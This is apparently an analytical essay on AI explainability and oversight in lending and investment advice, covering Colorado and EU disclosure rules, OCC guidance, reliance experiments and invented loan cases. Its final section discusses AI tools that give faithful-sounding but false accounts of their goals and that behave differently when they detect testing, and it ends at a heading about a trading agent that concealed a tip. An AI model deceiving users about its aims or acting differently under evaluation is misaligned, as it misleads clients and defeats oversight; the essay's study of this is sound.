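A bank with little bargaining power would benefit if the law made the supplier hand over information. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 and Article 13 of the EU's AI Act both do this, and they differ most in what they require about accuracy and explanation.

In Colorado, the duty falls on "developers" from 1 January 2027. According to Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act*, these include companies that make or sell a covered system or make a component intended for one, and anyone who intentionally modifies other technology so that it becomes covered. A bank that turned a general language model into a tool for ranking loan applicants could therefore become a developer. Similarly, under the European rule, a bank that builds a credit model and puts it into service under its own name counts as the supplier.

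PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189, the AI decision law that rewrites the rules* lists the documents a Colorado developer must provide. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide instructions for use and to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The table compares the two sets of requirements.

| Subject | Colorado | AI Act, Article 13 |
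| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and limits | Intended uses, known harmful or inappropriate uses, and known limitations | Intended purpose, limitations, and foreseeable circumstances that create risks |
| Accuracy | No figures listed | The level of accuracy, how the supplier measured it, and what could affect it |
| Data | Categories of training data, as far as known | Where appropriate, requirements for inputs and relevant information about training and test data |
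| Explaining output | Instructions for monitoring and meaningful human review, where applicable | Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output |
| Changes | Notice of material updates | Changes the supplier planned at the time of the initial assessment |
| Applies to credit models from | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027, with an exception for many existing systems |

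Article 13 would help more with the self-employed borrowers. It requires the supplier, where appropriate, to describe how the system performs for particular groups of people, so the bank might learn of a weakness before running its own test. In Colorado, the supplier must disclose the weakness only if it is a known limitation, so a supplier that has never tested the model on self-employed people has no such limitation to report.

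Neither law expressly requires the supplier to deliver the reasons for each refusal. Article 13 comes closest, but a supplier whose system cannot produce explanations may argue that the words "where applicable" exempt it from that requirement. The supplier would still have to meet the general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output. A bank that needs four accurate reasons for every refused applicant should therefore require them in the contract.

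In Colorado, suppliers can withhold source code, model weights and other trade secrets. Article 13 has no equivalent exemption, but it doesn't require code or weights either, and a bank can usually manage without them. Withholding the list of inputs does more harm, because the bank needs it for testing and for its letters. In the EU, a court or data protection authority decides separately whether a trade secret can be withheld from the client.

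The Colorado documents may also be less tailored than a bank would like. The law firm Finnegan notes that a developer may publish them as release notes as long as it notifies each deployer directly. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 for each violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A bank must disclose the system's version number only to the extent that the developer provided it, so the bank has some protection if it omits a number it never received.

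Contracts can't shift all the liability between a bank and its supplier. The Colorado General Assembly included rules in its Act for dividing fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under existing discrimination law. Finnegan says the Act also voids clauses that protect a party from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Because neither the bank nor the supplier can contract out of that liability, each has a reason to find out what the other did. This may improve disclosure more than the list of documents does.

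### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider these systems new and rapidly changing. The agencies leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems under its own governance. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, complains that bankers now have to sort out the difficult questions themselves.

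In April, the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI. They had apparently not issued it by mid-November 2026. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned, and no title in the OCC's list of bulletins up to 13 November matches it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has published a different request, about how it examines banks' information technology.

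Unnamed sources cited by CNA said the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. The sources said the regulators also asked about suppliers, subcontractors and "kill switches" that stop a system quickly.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such systems. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin named after the federal government's new term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure before a system's technical sophistication. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a language model that summarises the electrician's accounts for a loan officer needs lighter controls than one that refuses her loan, even if both use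 the same software.

Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that examiners may consider several factors, including whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs and whether it relies on a third party's model. Generative and agentic systems are also harder to validate than a scorecard. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or if a supplier can change its behaviour. The monthly check with old applications would be less informative for a language model, because its answers vary even when nobody has altered it. The bank would have to repeat each request many times and compare the range of answers.

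The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The firm, which advises clients on AI contracts, calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically about AI.

### Where complex models fall short of existing guidance

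Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that assists supervisors. It appeared in September 2025, before SR 26-2. They compared guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States with what banks can know about complex models. Few of the guidance documents mentioned explainability, but many of their requirements depended on it.

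A bank is supposed to document a model's theory, assumptions and logic. The developers of a neural network can describe its structure and how they trained it, but they can't conclusively trace a result to a particular combination of inputs. Directors are supposed to understand models well enough to question them, and an independent validator is supposed to judge whether the concept is sound. The validator has little basis for that judgment if the supplier won't explain its model. This problem is greatest with large language models, because most banks can't afford to build their own and have to rely on suppliers.

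Some guidance also requires a bank to follow a set procedure whenever a model changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues ask what counts as a change when a model updates itself as new data arrive. A bank that counted every update would be reviewing its model constantly, but if it counted none, the model could drift far from the version its validators approved.

They also point out that supervisors ask for stricter controls on riskier models, and that a model nobody can explain tends to get a high risk rating. The models that are hardest to explain therefore tend to face the strictest requirements for explanation.

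As a first step, they suggest that developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs in a variety of conditions. Their more far-reaching proposal is a waiver. A bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as these:

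- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results
- continuous monitoring of its output, with better control of data and more human oversight
- "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw it quickly if a serious fault appears in an important use.

They are more cautious about models that calculate capital. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and a bank whose model underestimates risk will hold too little of it. They suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of risk, or setting a stricter minimum for the result. Suppose the supervisors' standard formula gives a requirement of £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million. If the minimum is 72.5% of the standard result, the bank needs £72.5 million. If it is raised to 85%, the bank needs £85 million.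 The minimum limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands what is wrong with it.

The waiver is hard to apply because it is meant for models whose "explainability gap is limited", so someone has to measure the gap. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note a weakness of current methods, which is that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The tests that ranked the same explanations in opposite orders suggest that a bank could often find a test that made its gap look small.

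American banks hardly need a waiver from SR 26-2, since it sets no binding standard. They can already choose benchmarking where theory is impractical. The agencies have given banks much of the flexibility that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose, without making it conditional on the safeguards.

### Can safeguards replace understanding?

Critics can answer that a safeguard catches only the faults someone thought to look for. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, made a similar argument in 2001, when it was preparing to let banks use their own credit risk models. It warned that a "black box" that staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the bank's estimates. The rule in the United Arab Emirates follows the same reasoning.

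The objection is strong for loan refusals. Consistency tests would pass a model that underestimated the risk of self-employed borrowers by the same amount every time. Monitoring would eventually reveal the resulting defaults, perhaps two years later, but not the good borrowers the model had refused, because the bank never sees whether they would have repaid. A circuit breaker needs a definition of "extreme", and a reviewer can correct only results he has reason to doubt. But a validator who could read the model might notice before the first loan that it treated a missing tax return as an income of zero.

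But understanding a model also has limits as a safeguard. Someone reading a model would probably not notice that it predicted 50 defaults among self-employed borrowers instead of 90, but a simple comparison with past loans revealed the error immediately. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that a ban on complex models could keep banks from improving how they manage risk and serve clients.

Safeguards can therefore make up for much of a bank's ignorance about a model when mistakes come to light quickly. If a model flags suspicious card payments and staff telephone the customers the same day, the bank soon learns which flags were wrong. But it may never learn that it wrongly refused a loan. A waiver from a bank supervisor also wouldn't release the lender from its duty under other laws to give the electrician reasons, so a lender could meet all the waiver's conditions and still be unable to write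 a lawful letter.

### Understandable to whom?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that IAIS would let insurers restrict complex models to challenging and fine-tuning traditional ones. Insurers could then benefit from complex models without depending on them. A bank could do the same by letting its scorecard decide and using a neural network to flag refusals that seem mistaken. If the network rated the electrician a good risk, a loan officer would look at her file again. The reasons given to her would still come from the scorecard, but the bank would lose some of the network's accuracy. IAIS suggests that insurers consider simpler models for high-risk uses where explanation tools are too weak.

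The IAIS also wants explanations tailored to their recipients. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most guidance on models doesn't distinguish between recipients, and they think a bank may need several explanation methods to serve everyone.

Canada's draft Guideline E-23, issued in 2023 by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, expected validators to check that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. A model that predicted accurately could therefore still fail validation if the people who had to use its results could not follow them. SR 26-2 has no comparable test. The Canadian office published the final guideline, which explicitly includes AI models, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027.

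The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities in major economies, is concerned with risks to the whole financial system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite its 2024 warning that complex models with limited explainability can increase risk at firms that govern AI poorly. If many banks buy from the same supplier, they may also make the same mistake at the same time. SR 26-2 partly addresses this by advising a bank to consider its models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. But a bank can't see its competitors' models. If ten lenders use the model that underrates the electrician, all ten will refuse her, and each may take the other refusals as a sign that its own was right. A supervisor that examines several of these lenders can more easily notice the shared mistake.

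## What explanation does a professional need from an AI tool?

A supervisor may discover a model's mistake long after the refusals have gone out. But the loan officer sees the score while he can still change the decision, so he needs different information than the electrician does.

| | The client | The professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the explanation is useful | Usually after the decision, though an investment client also needs it before agreeing to buy | Before the decision |
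| What it should contain | The main facts behind the result, in plain words | How uncertain the result is, which data are missing, where each figure came from, and in which cases the tool works badly |
| What it helps them do | Correct a record, contest the decision, improve an application or go elsewhere | Accept the result, check it or override it |
| Who answers for the result | The firm answers to the client | The professional answers to the firm, and neither can pass the blame to the tool |

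A loan officer can easily misread how uncertain a prediction is when the screen shows only a single figure. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of default and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. If the 10% comes from 400 defaults among 4,000 similar borrowers, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 11%, and the officer can approve the loan without much worry. If it comes from 4 defaults among 40, the interval runs from about 4% to 23%, and the officer should look for other evidence.

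Missing data can be just as hard to see, because many models replace a missing value with an average. A score based on half a file then looks as complete as any other. The officer needs a plain warning, such as "No tax return on file; the model used the average income for this occupation." He also needs to know if the supplier never tested the model on sole traders. A list of feature attributions doesn't include either piece of information.

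Bank supervisors already expect professionals to get some of this explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to explain a model's merits and limitations to the people who use it. US guidance from 2011, since replaced, said that business units using a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results made no sense.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

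Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of high-risk systems, including credit scoring models. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, the supplier must deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
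- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the bank, as deployer, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A loan officer whose manager demands a written defence of every override has little authority in practice, even if the system allows overrides. The bank must also check that the input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. For credit models, both articles apply from 2 December 2027, with the exception for many existing systems.

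The duties in these two articles fall on the supplier and the bank. The loan officer answers to his employer, and neither article makes him personally liable to the electrician. If he always follows the score, his involvement may be only nominal, and under the SCHUFA ruling the score itself can then count as the decision.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the problem that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between suppliers and deployers. The supplier has to enable the officer to stay aware of the bias, but the bank decides how many files he must finish in an hour. An officer with four minutes per file may accept the score even if he knows about automation bias.

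Inspectors will find it hard to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the officer took a course and has an override button, but not that he catches mistakes. To test that, the bank could mix files with known errors into his ordinary work and count how many he finds. The bank would have to make sure that these fictitious or altered files don't lead to real decisions.

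Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover most software that investment advisers use. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, a system that classifies customers to assess whether a product suits them is not high-risk, as long as the classification is not used to assess their creditworthiness. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm note, describes the Commission's guidelines on this list as a draft open for consultation, so what counts as high-risk may still change.

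The Commission also gives an example from healthcare. A tool that only summarises medical reports for an official who decides about benefits is exempt from the high-risk rules, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. By analogy, a language model that summarises the electrician's accounts might be exempt too, but only if the loan officer reviews the accounts himself, which is the work the bank hoped to avoid.

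### What an investment adviser must be able to justify

In both the EU and the UK, a firm that gives investment advice remains responsible for assessing whether an investment suits the client, even if software does all or part of the work. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets supervisor, applies this principle to AI in *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which holds a firm's management responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The guidance also covers employees who use ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge. ESMA expects firms to keep records of the data sources and algorithms they use and of any changes to them.

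Suppose an adviser's tool recommends that a client move €80,000 from a fund costing 0.3% a year to one costing 1.1%. The client would pay €640 more each year, plus a one-time €800 to switch, for a total of €4,000 over five years, ignoring growth.

Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), which interpret the EU's main law on investment services, a retail client should receive a report before switching investments that clearly explains whether the benefits exceed the costs. The firm should be able to justify recommending a product over an equivalent cheaper one. It must also keep records that let someone establish later why it gave the advice.

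If the tool reports only that the new fund is a "92% match", the adviser can't tell the client how it is better than the old one. If the tool reports that the old fund has 60% of its money in ten technology companies and the new one has 15%, she can check both funds' holdings and ask the client whether lower concentration is worth €4,000.

An adviser can safely use an opaque tool to find candidate funds if she then examines them herself. The legal question is whether the fund suits the client, and she can answer that from her own analysis without explaining how the software ranked the funds. But if she accepts the recommendation first and looks for reasons afterwards, her record of why the firm gave the advice will be incomplete. It might leave out, for example, that the software ranks funds partly by what the firm earns from them.

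Under ESMA's guidelines, employees who help define an automated tool should understand its rationale, risks and rules and be able to review its advice. The guidelines do not clearly require every adviser to understand the algorithm, so the adviser who meets the client may have to rely on those colleagues.

It can even be unclear who gave the advice. In *Attribution of investment advice in split or system-supported workflows* (2026), a firm or adviser asked ESMA about arrangements in which one employee meets the client and explains a course of action, while a separate step produces the suitability statement. ESMA rejected the question, so firms have to decide in their own procedures who must be able to defend the recommendation.

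Germany's rules on credit advice are similar. When Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ completed their legal analysis in October 2025, the rules covered only mortgage advice, but the government's draft law extended them to consumer credit.

### The American rules and the proposal that the SEC withdrew

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies Regulation Best Interest to brokers who make recommendations to retail customers. Brokers must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation. They must also have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the particular customer's best interest, and may not put their own interests first. Investment advisers, who are regulated separately, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which includes duties of care and loyalty.

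Neither duty has an exception for recommendations from software. A "92% match" gives a broker no reasonable basis unless he knows what the percentage measures and whether it accounts for costs. However, Regulation Best Interest doesn't generally require him to write down the basis for every recommendation, so an American customer may never receive an explanation like the one in the European report.

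The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, takes a similar approach to generative AI. In June 2024, it reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to these tools as they do to any other. In its December 2025 annual oversight report, it suggested that firms consider logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version, and having people review the results. With such a log, a firm can reconstruct what the adviser saw, though not why the language model produced it.

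In July 2023 the SEC proposed going further by requiring firms to identify conflicts of interest in the technology they use to predict or guide investors' behaviour, and to eliminate or neutralise those that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. The rule would have favoured tools that firms can explain, because a firm has to find a conflict before it can neutralise it. Critics objected that the rule's definition of technology was broad enough to include simple spreadsheets, and that existing duties already covered conflicts.

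The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, together with 13 others. It had never taken effect, so brokers and advisers owe their clients the same duties as before. The proposal would have specifically required them to look for conflicts inside the software.

### Experiments with loans, prices and investments

All these duties are based on the assumption that professionals make better decisions with a tool when they understand its output. Researchers have tested this repeatedly, and the results are mixed at best.

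In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited online to predict whether borrowers would repay loans and whether defendants would break the conditions of their pretrial release. Participants generally predicted better with a statistical model's help than without it. But they could not judge how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. This was true in every version of the experiment, including one that explained the model's predictions.

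Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for cases where a person and a tool together do better than either alone. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from a tool that was about as accurate as they were. The person and tool together outperformed either alone, but adding explanations did not improve results further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the tool's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

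*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments, one in which property experts estimated the asking prices of German apartments and one in which laypeople played a simplified investment game. Explanations that showed each factor's influence changed how participants weighed the information and what they believed about the task. Participants adjusted their beliefs more readily when an explanation agreed with what they already thought, so mistaken beliefs could persist or grow. An explanation can therefore affect an adviser's later decisions, including those she makes without the tool.

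More recent studies of lending have not settled the matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people each judged eight loan requests. Some worked alone, some saw only the tool's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. Feature-based explanations, the most studied kind, did not make participants' judgments more accurate than the other conditions did.

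Counterfactuals did better. When the prediction was right, they increased reliance on the tool and reduced mental effort. The researchers report higher overall accuracy in their abstract, but in their list of contributions they write only of "potentially" improving it, so the accuracy gain is promising but not established.

### Better decisions or more agreement?

An explanation can raise a professional's overall accuracy while making them worse at catching the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 loan files. Without an explanation, a loan officer accepts 68 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he makes 78 good decisions. With a persuasive explanation, he accepts 76 of the right ones but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, so he makes 80 good decisions.

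The bank would see an improvement of two percentage points. But the officer now accepts 80% of the wrong recommendations instead of 50%, and he is no more accurate than the tool would be without him.

Among self-employed applicants, suppose the tool is right in only 60 files out of 100. If the officer accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, the explanation makes his decisions worse:

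| Good decisions out of 100 | Tool right in 80 files | Tool right in 60 files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool alone | 80 | 60 |
| Officer with the tool, no explanation | 78 | 71 |
| Officer with the tool and the explanation | 80 | 65 |

At these rates, the explanation helps only if the tool is right more than 75% of the time. A persuasive explanation does the most damage where the tool is weakest, which is also where the officer is most useful. A bank could miss this if it tests the explanation on a typical mixture of applicants.

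Agreement with a wrong recommendation isn't always over-reliance, because the officer might have made the same mistake alone. *From Text to Trust* (2025) accounts for this by including people who never saw the recommendations and counting how often their decisions matched the wrong ones. If officers accept wrong recommendations in 16 of 20 files, but would have made the same mistake unaided in 8 of them, the tool and its explanation account for only about half of the wrong acceptances.

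### Explanations in conversation

Language models make explanations easier to use because an officer can ask questions in ordinary words. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 participants in a loan approval task. Each participant first judged an applicant from 11 facts without the tool, then saw the tool's prediction and could change the decision.

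Some participants could explore the prediction on a dashboard, and others could ask a chatbot about it. Both tools offered feature attributions and counterfactuals and let participants enter different facts to see the new result. In one version, a language model turned these results into fluent answers.

Participants understood and trusted the system somewhat more with the chatbot than with the dashboard. But both groups clearly over-relied on the prediction, and the language model made this worse. He et al. suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the system better than they do.

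An officer who asks a chatbot five questions about a score and gets five sensible answers likely faces this danger, because all five may repeat the same wrong figure from the file. The experiment can't establish how often experienced lenders would be misled this way, since they have seen many loans go bad and know which documents tend to contain mistakes. Unlike most participants in experiments, they also work under time pressure and have to defend their decisions.

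*From Text to Trust* got better results by showing people only part of a language model's analysis. Its participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Showing them the model's analysis of every fact in a case did not significantly improve their decisions. When an algorithm selected which pieces of analysis to show, participants almost always had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct recommendation.

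A bank that adopts this method has to trust the selecting algorithm as well, because it decides what the officer doesn't see.

### Two loan files

The following invented cases involve a bank that refuses applicants with a default probability above 20%. In the first, a self-employed caterer asks for £20,000 to buy an oven. The tool gives her a default probability of 24% and lists its main inputs:

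| Input | Value used | Source | Effect on her risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly income | £4,200 | Scanned tax return | Raises it strongly |
| Loan amount | £20,000 | Application form | Raises it slightly |
| Missed payments | None | Credit bureau | Lowers it |

The officer notices that £4,200 is less than her rent. He opens the tax return and finds that the figure is £42,000; the scanning software had dropped a zero. When he corrects the figure and runs the model again, her default probability falls to 10%, and he approves the loan.

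The value and its source exposed the error. If the tool had shown only "Income is low for the size of the loan", the explanation would have described the model's calculation correctly, and he might well have accepted it because many caterers have a bad year.

In the second case, a self-employed decorator also asks for £20,000. The tool gives her a default probability of 9%, and a language model adds an explanation: "Income rose from £28,000 to £46,000 last year. The applicant has never missed a payment, and her growing business can support the loan." The officer approves the loan.

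But the software had counted every payment into her account last year as income, including an £18,000 loan from another lender. With an income of £28,000 and a second loan to repay, her default probability would have been 23%.

The explanation was faithful to the model, which had rated her low risk because of her income and clean record. But a faithful explanation of a calculation with wrong inputs repeats the error, and this one also gave a reason not to look further. The growth in the decorator's income seemed consistent with a healthy business, while the caterer's income looked absurd next to her rent.

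Nobody outside the bank is likely to find the second mistake either. The decorator gets her loan, so she has no refusal letter to question. She may discover the problem only when she can't make both sets of repayments.

### Confidence, a first judgement and evidence

Showing the tool's confidence is an easy remedy, but it would not have helped with the decorator. The model could have been very confident about someone who earned £46,000, but that confidence applied to the decorator only if the figures in the file were right. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, high confidence made participants rely on the tool more and think less hard. Relying on the tool's confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, so that predictions with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

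*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* cites a 2020 income prediction experiment in which confidence figures affected trust, with no evidence that they improved accuracy. It also cites a 2023 stock trading task in which people relied too much on confident but wrong predictions, especially when the explanation consisted of similar past cases.

A bank can instead make the officer record a judgement before seeing the score. This is a "cognitive forcing" measure, which interrupts quick agreement and makes the user think. In a literature review, He and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which such measures reduced over-reliance. They also report that even participants who enjoy demanding mental work trusted and liked these measures less than simple explanations.

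Making a first judgement does not always prevent over-reliance. All the participants in the 2025 chatbot experiment decided alone before they saw the prediction, and they still over-relied on it. They chose only between "creditworthy" and "not creditworthy", and a judgement like that is easy to abandon when a detailed explanation supports the opposite answer. A more specific first judgement might work better. If the decorator's officer had written down her income from the bank statements, he would probably have arrived at £28,000, and the tool's £46,000 would have stood out. This would take up some of the time the bank had hoped to save, so the bank might require it only for large loans or unusual incomes.

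Checkable evidence addresses the problem more directly. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the model also provided sources, they relied less on the wrong answers. Inconsistencies in an explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, so a tool that edits out every contradiction may remove a useful warning.

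In the decorator's case, the tool could link its income figure to the payments it had added up. If the officer opened the link, he would see a single payment of £18,000 from a finance company. The link would have to lead to the right statement, since a language model can cite a document that does not support its claim. But checking one figure takes him much less time than reading three years of accounts.

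A loan officer can check the model's inputs, such as an applicant's earnings, against documents, but no document can confirm that she will repay over the next five years. He also cannot check from a single file how much weight the model gives the inputs. For that he depends on the bank's validators, who can warn him if, for example, the model underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers.

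A bank officer needs warnings about an AI tool's limitations in a form he can use. In an experiment cited by He and colleagues, a short tutorial on a system's limitations reduced over-reliance. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested a more specific warning, giving people information about a tool's bias alongside its advice on parole. It reports fairer decisions, but the participants were not experts and the information about bias was simulated. A bank would first have to measure the bias in its own model, then tell the officer which applicants it affects and in which direction. A general warning that the tool may be biased would give him a reason to distrust every score without helping him decide which ones to check.

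## Can an explanation show that an AI system pursues the goals its users intend?

A loan officer who knows that a model underestimates defaults among self-employed borrowers can allow for the error. But even a model that predicts defaults accurately can work against the bank or its clients if they need more than that prediction. A list of reasons for one score may not reveal this conflict. A language model's description of its own aims may be fluent but wrong.

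Here, a system "pursues" a goal if its outputs regularly promote it. It does not have to want anything, so even a scorecard can pursue the wrong goal.

### Reasons, objectives and intended goals

Three questions are distinct: why a system produced one output, what its developers trained it to predict or maximise, and whether that objective matches the intended goal, which is what users want the system to achieve. The table separates them for a credit model and for a tool that recommends investment funds.

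| Question | Credit model | Advice tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why this output? | The applicant has a clean payment record and low card use | The fund suits a client who will invest for ten years |
| What did the developers train it to predict or maximise? | Whether a borrower will default within two years | A score that combines suitability with the firm's revenue |
| Does that match the intended goal? | Only partly, because the lender must also check that the borrower can afford the loan | No, because the client wants the most suitable fund |

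Suppose a care assistant takes home £1,900 a month and spends £1,350 on rent and bills. She borrows money for a new kitchen, and the £310 monthly repayments leave her £240 for food, transport and everything else. She makes every payment by borrowing from her sister and putting off going to the dentist, so her loan counts as a success in the model's training data.

The FCA's rules require more of a British consumer lender, which must consider whether the borrower can repay without borrowing more and without significant harm to her finances. An explanation might attribute the model's approval of the care assistant to her clean record, her low card use and her six years in the same job, and all of these reasons can be faithful. But a feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs, whatever that output measures, so it cannot show that the output measures the wrong thing.

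A professional who reads many such lists may still notice that rent and childcare never appear. In that case, the model probably does not use them, and the bank needs a separate affordability check. But if monthly spending does appear, the model may be using it only to predict default, not to check affordability.

The advice tool shows what a list of reasons can reveal. With invented figures, it compares two funds for one client:

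| | Fund A | Fund B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitability for this client (out of 100) | 80 | 76 |
| Firm's yearly revenue (% of the sum invested) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Tool's score (suitability + 10 × revenue) | 82 | 86 |

The tool recommends fund B, which scores 86. An explanation that splits this score into parts attributes 76 points to suitability and only 10 to revenue, so revenue looks like a minor factor. But a comparison with fund A shows that fund B scores 4 points lower on suitability and 8 points higher on revenue, so revenue decided the recommendation. As with refused loans, what the reader learns depends on the comparison used, and an adviser should ask why the tool recommended this fund over the best alternative.

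Now suppose the supplier instead trained the tool on past sales, to predict which fund an adviser would sell to a given client. The advisers earned bonuses for selling fund B. The tool's inputs are the client's age, savings and investment horizon, but not revenue. It will still tend to recommend fund B, and every faithful list of its reasons will contain only facts about the client.

Reasons can therefore reveal a mismatch caused by an input, but not one caused by the choice of what to predict. To find the second kind, someone has to know what target the developers used and where the examples came from. Under SR 26-2, developers are expected to state the model's purpose in writing, and the bank can compare that statement with the target.

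### When an explanation is evidence of a goal

An explanation counts as evidence that a system pursues the intended goal if it meets four conditions:

- It is faithful to what the system did.
- It refers to the objective and not only to facts about the case.
- It predicts what the system will do in new cases.
- A system with other goals would be unlikely to give it.

The explanations banks use tend to fail different conditions. Shapley values can be faithful, but they do not refer to the objective. A language model can refer to an objective by writing "I chose this fund because it is best for the client", but that explanation may not be faithful.

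Predicting new cases is a demanding condition only if they include some where different goals would lead to different recommendations. Suppose the most suitable fund is also the most profitable one for 90 of the firm's next 100 clients. The statement "the tool always picks the most suitable fund" will predict 90 recommendations correctly even if the tool selects funds only by profit. A tester can learn which goal the tool pursues from the other ten clients, whose most suitable fund is not the most profitable one.

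The last condition can be put in numbers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is well aimed after some piece of evidence:

New odds = old odds × (share of well-aimed systems that produce the evidence ÷ share of other systems that produce it)

Suppose a bank starts out believing that the odds are 9 to 1 that its advice tool puts the client first. It asks the tool to explain a recommendation, and the explanation mentions only the client's needs. If tools that put the client first give such an explanation 95% of the time and other tools give one 80% of the time, the odds rise only to about 10.7 to 1, because a tool that favours the firm's revenue can produce nearly the same text.

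The bank then runs a behavioural test on clients for whom the suitable fund and the profitable fund differ. If 95% of well-aimed tools pass and 20% of the others do, a pass on this test alone raises the odds that the tool is well aimed from 9:1 to about 43:1.

| What the bank observes | Well-aimed tools | Other tools | Odds, starting from 9 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An explanation about the client's needs | 95% | 80% | 10.7 to 1 |
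| Some other explanation | 5% | 20% | 2.25 to 1 |
| A pass on the behavioural test | 95% | 20% | 43 to 1 |
| A failure on the behavioural test | 5% | 80% | 0.56 to 1 |

In this example, an explanation that mentions the firm's commission lowers the probability that the tool is well aimed from 90% to about 69%, while a client-centred one raises it only to about 91%. The first should therefore worry the bank much more than the second should reassure it.

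Asking again does not help much either. A tool that describes a revenue-driven choice in terms of the client's needs once will probably do so every time, so a tenth good explanation adds almost nothing to the first. If the ten explanations were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise the odds to about 50 to 1.

These percentages are invented, and the bank would not know them for a real tool. The behavioural test is also less useful if a tool can detect that it is being tested. If 60% of tools with the wrong goals passed because they behaved differently under test, a pass would raise the odds that a tool has the right goals to only about 14 to 1.

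### The trading agent that concealed a tip

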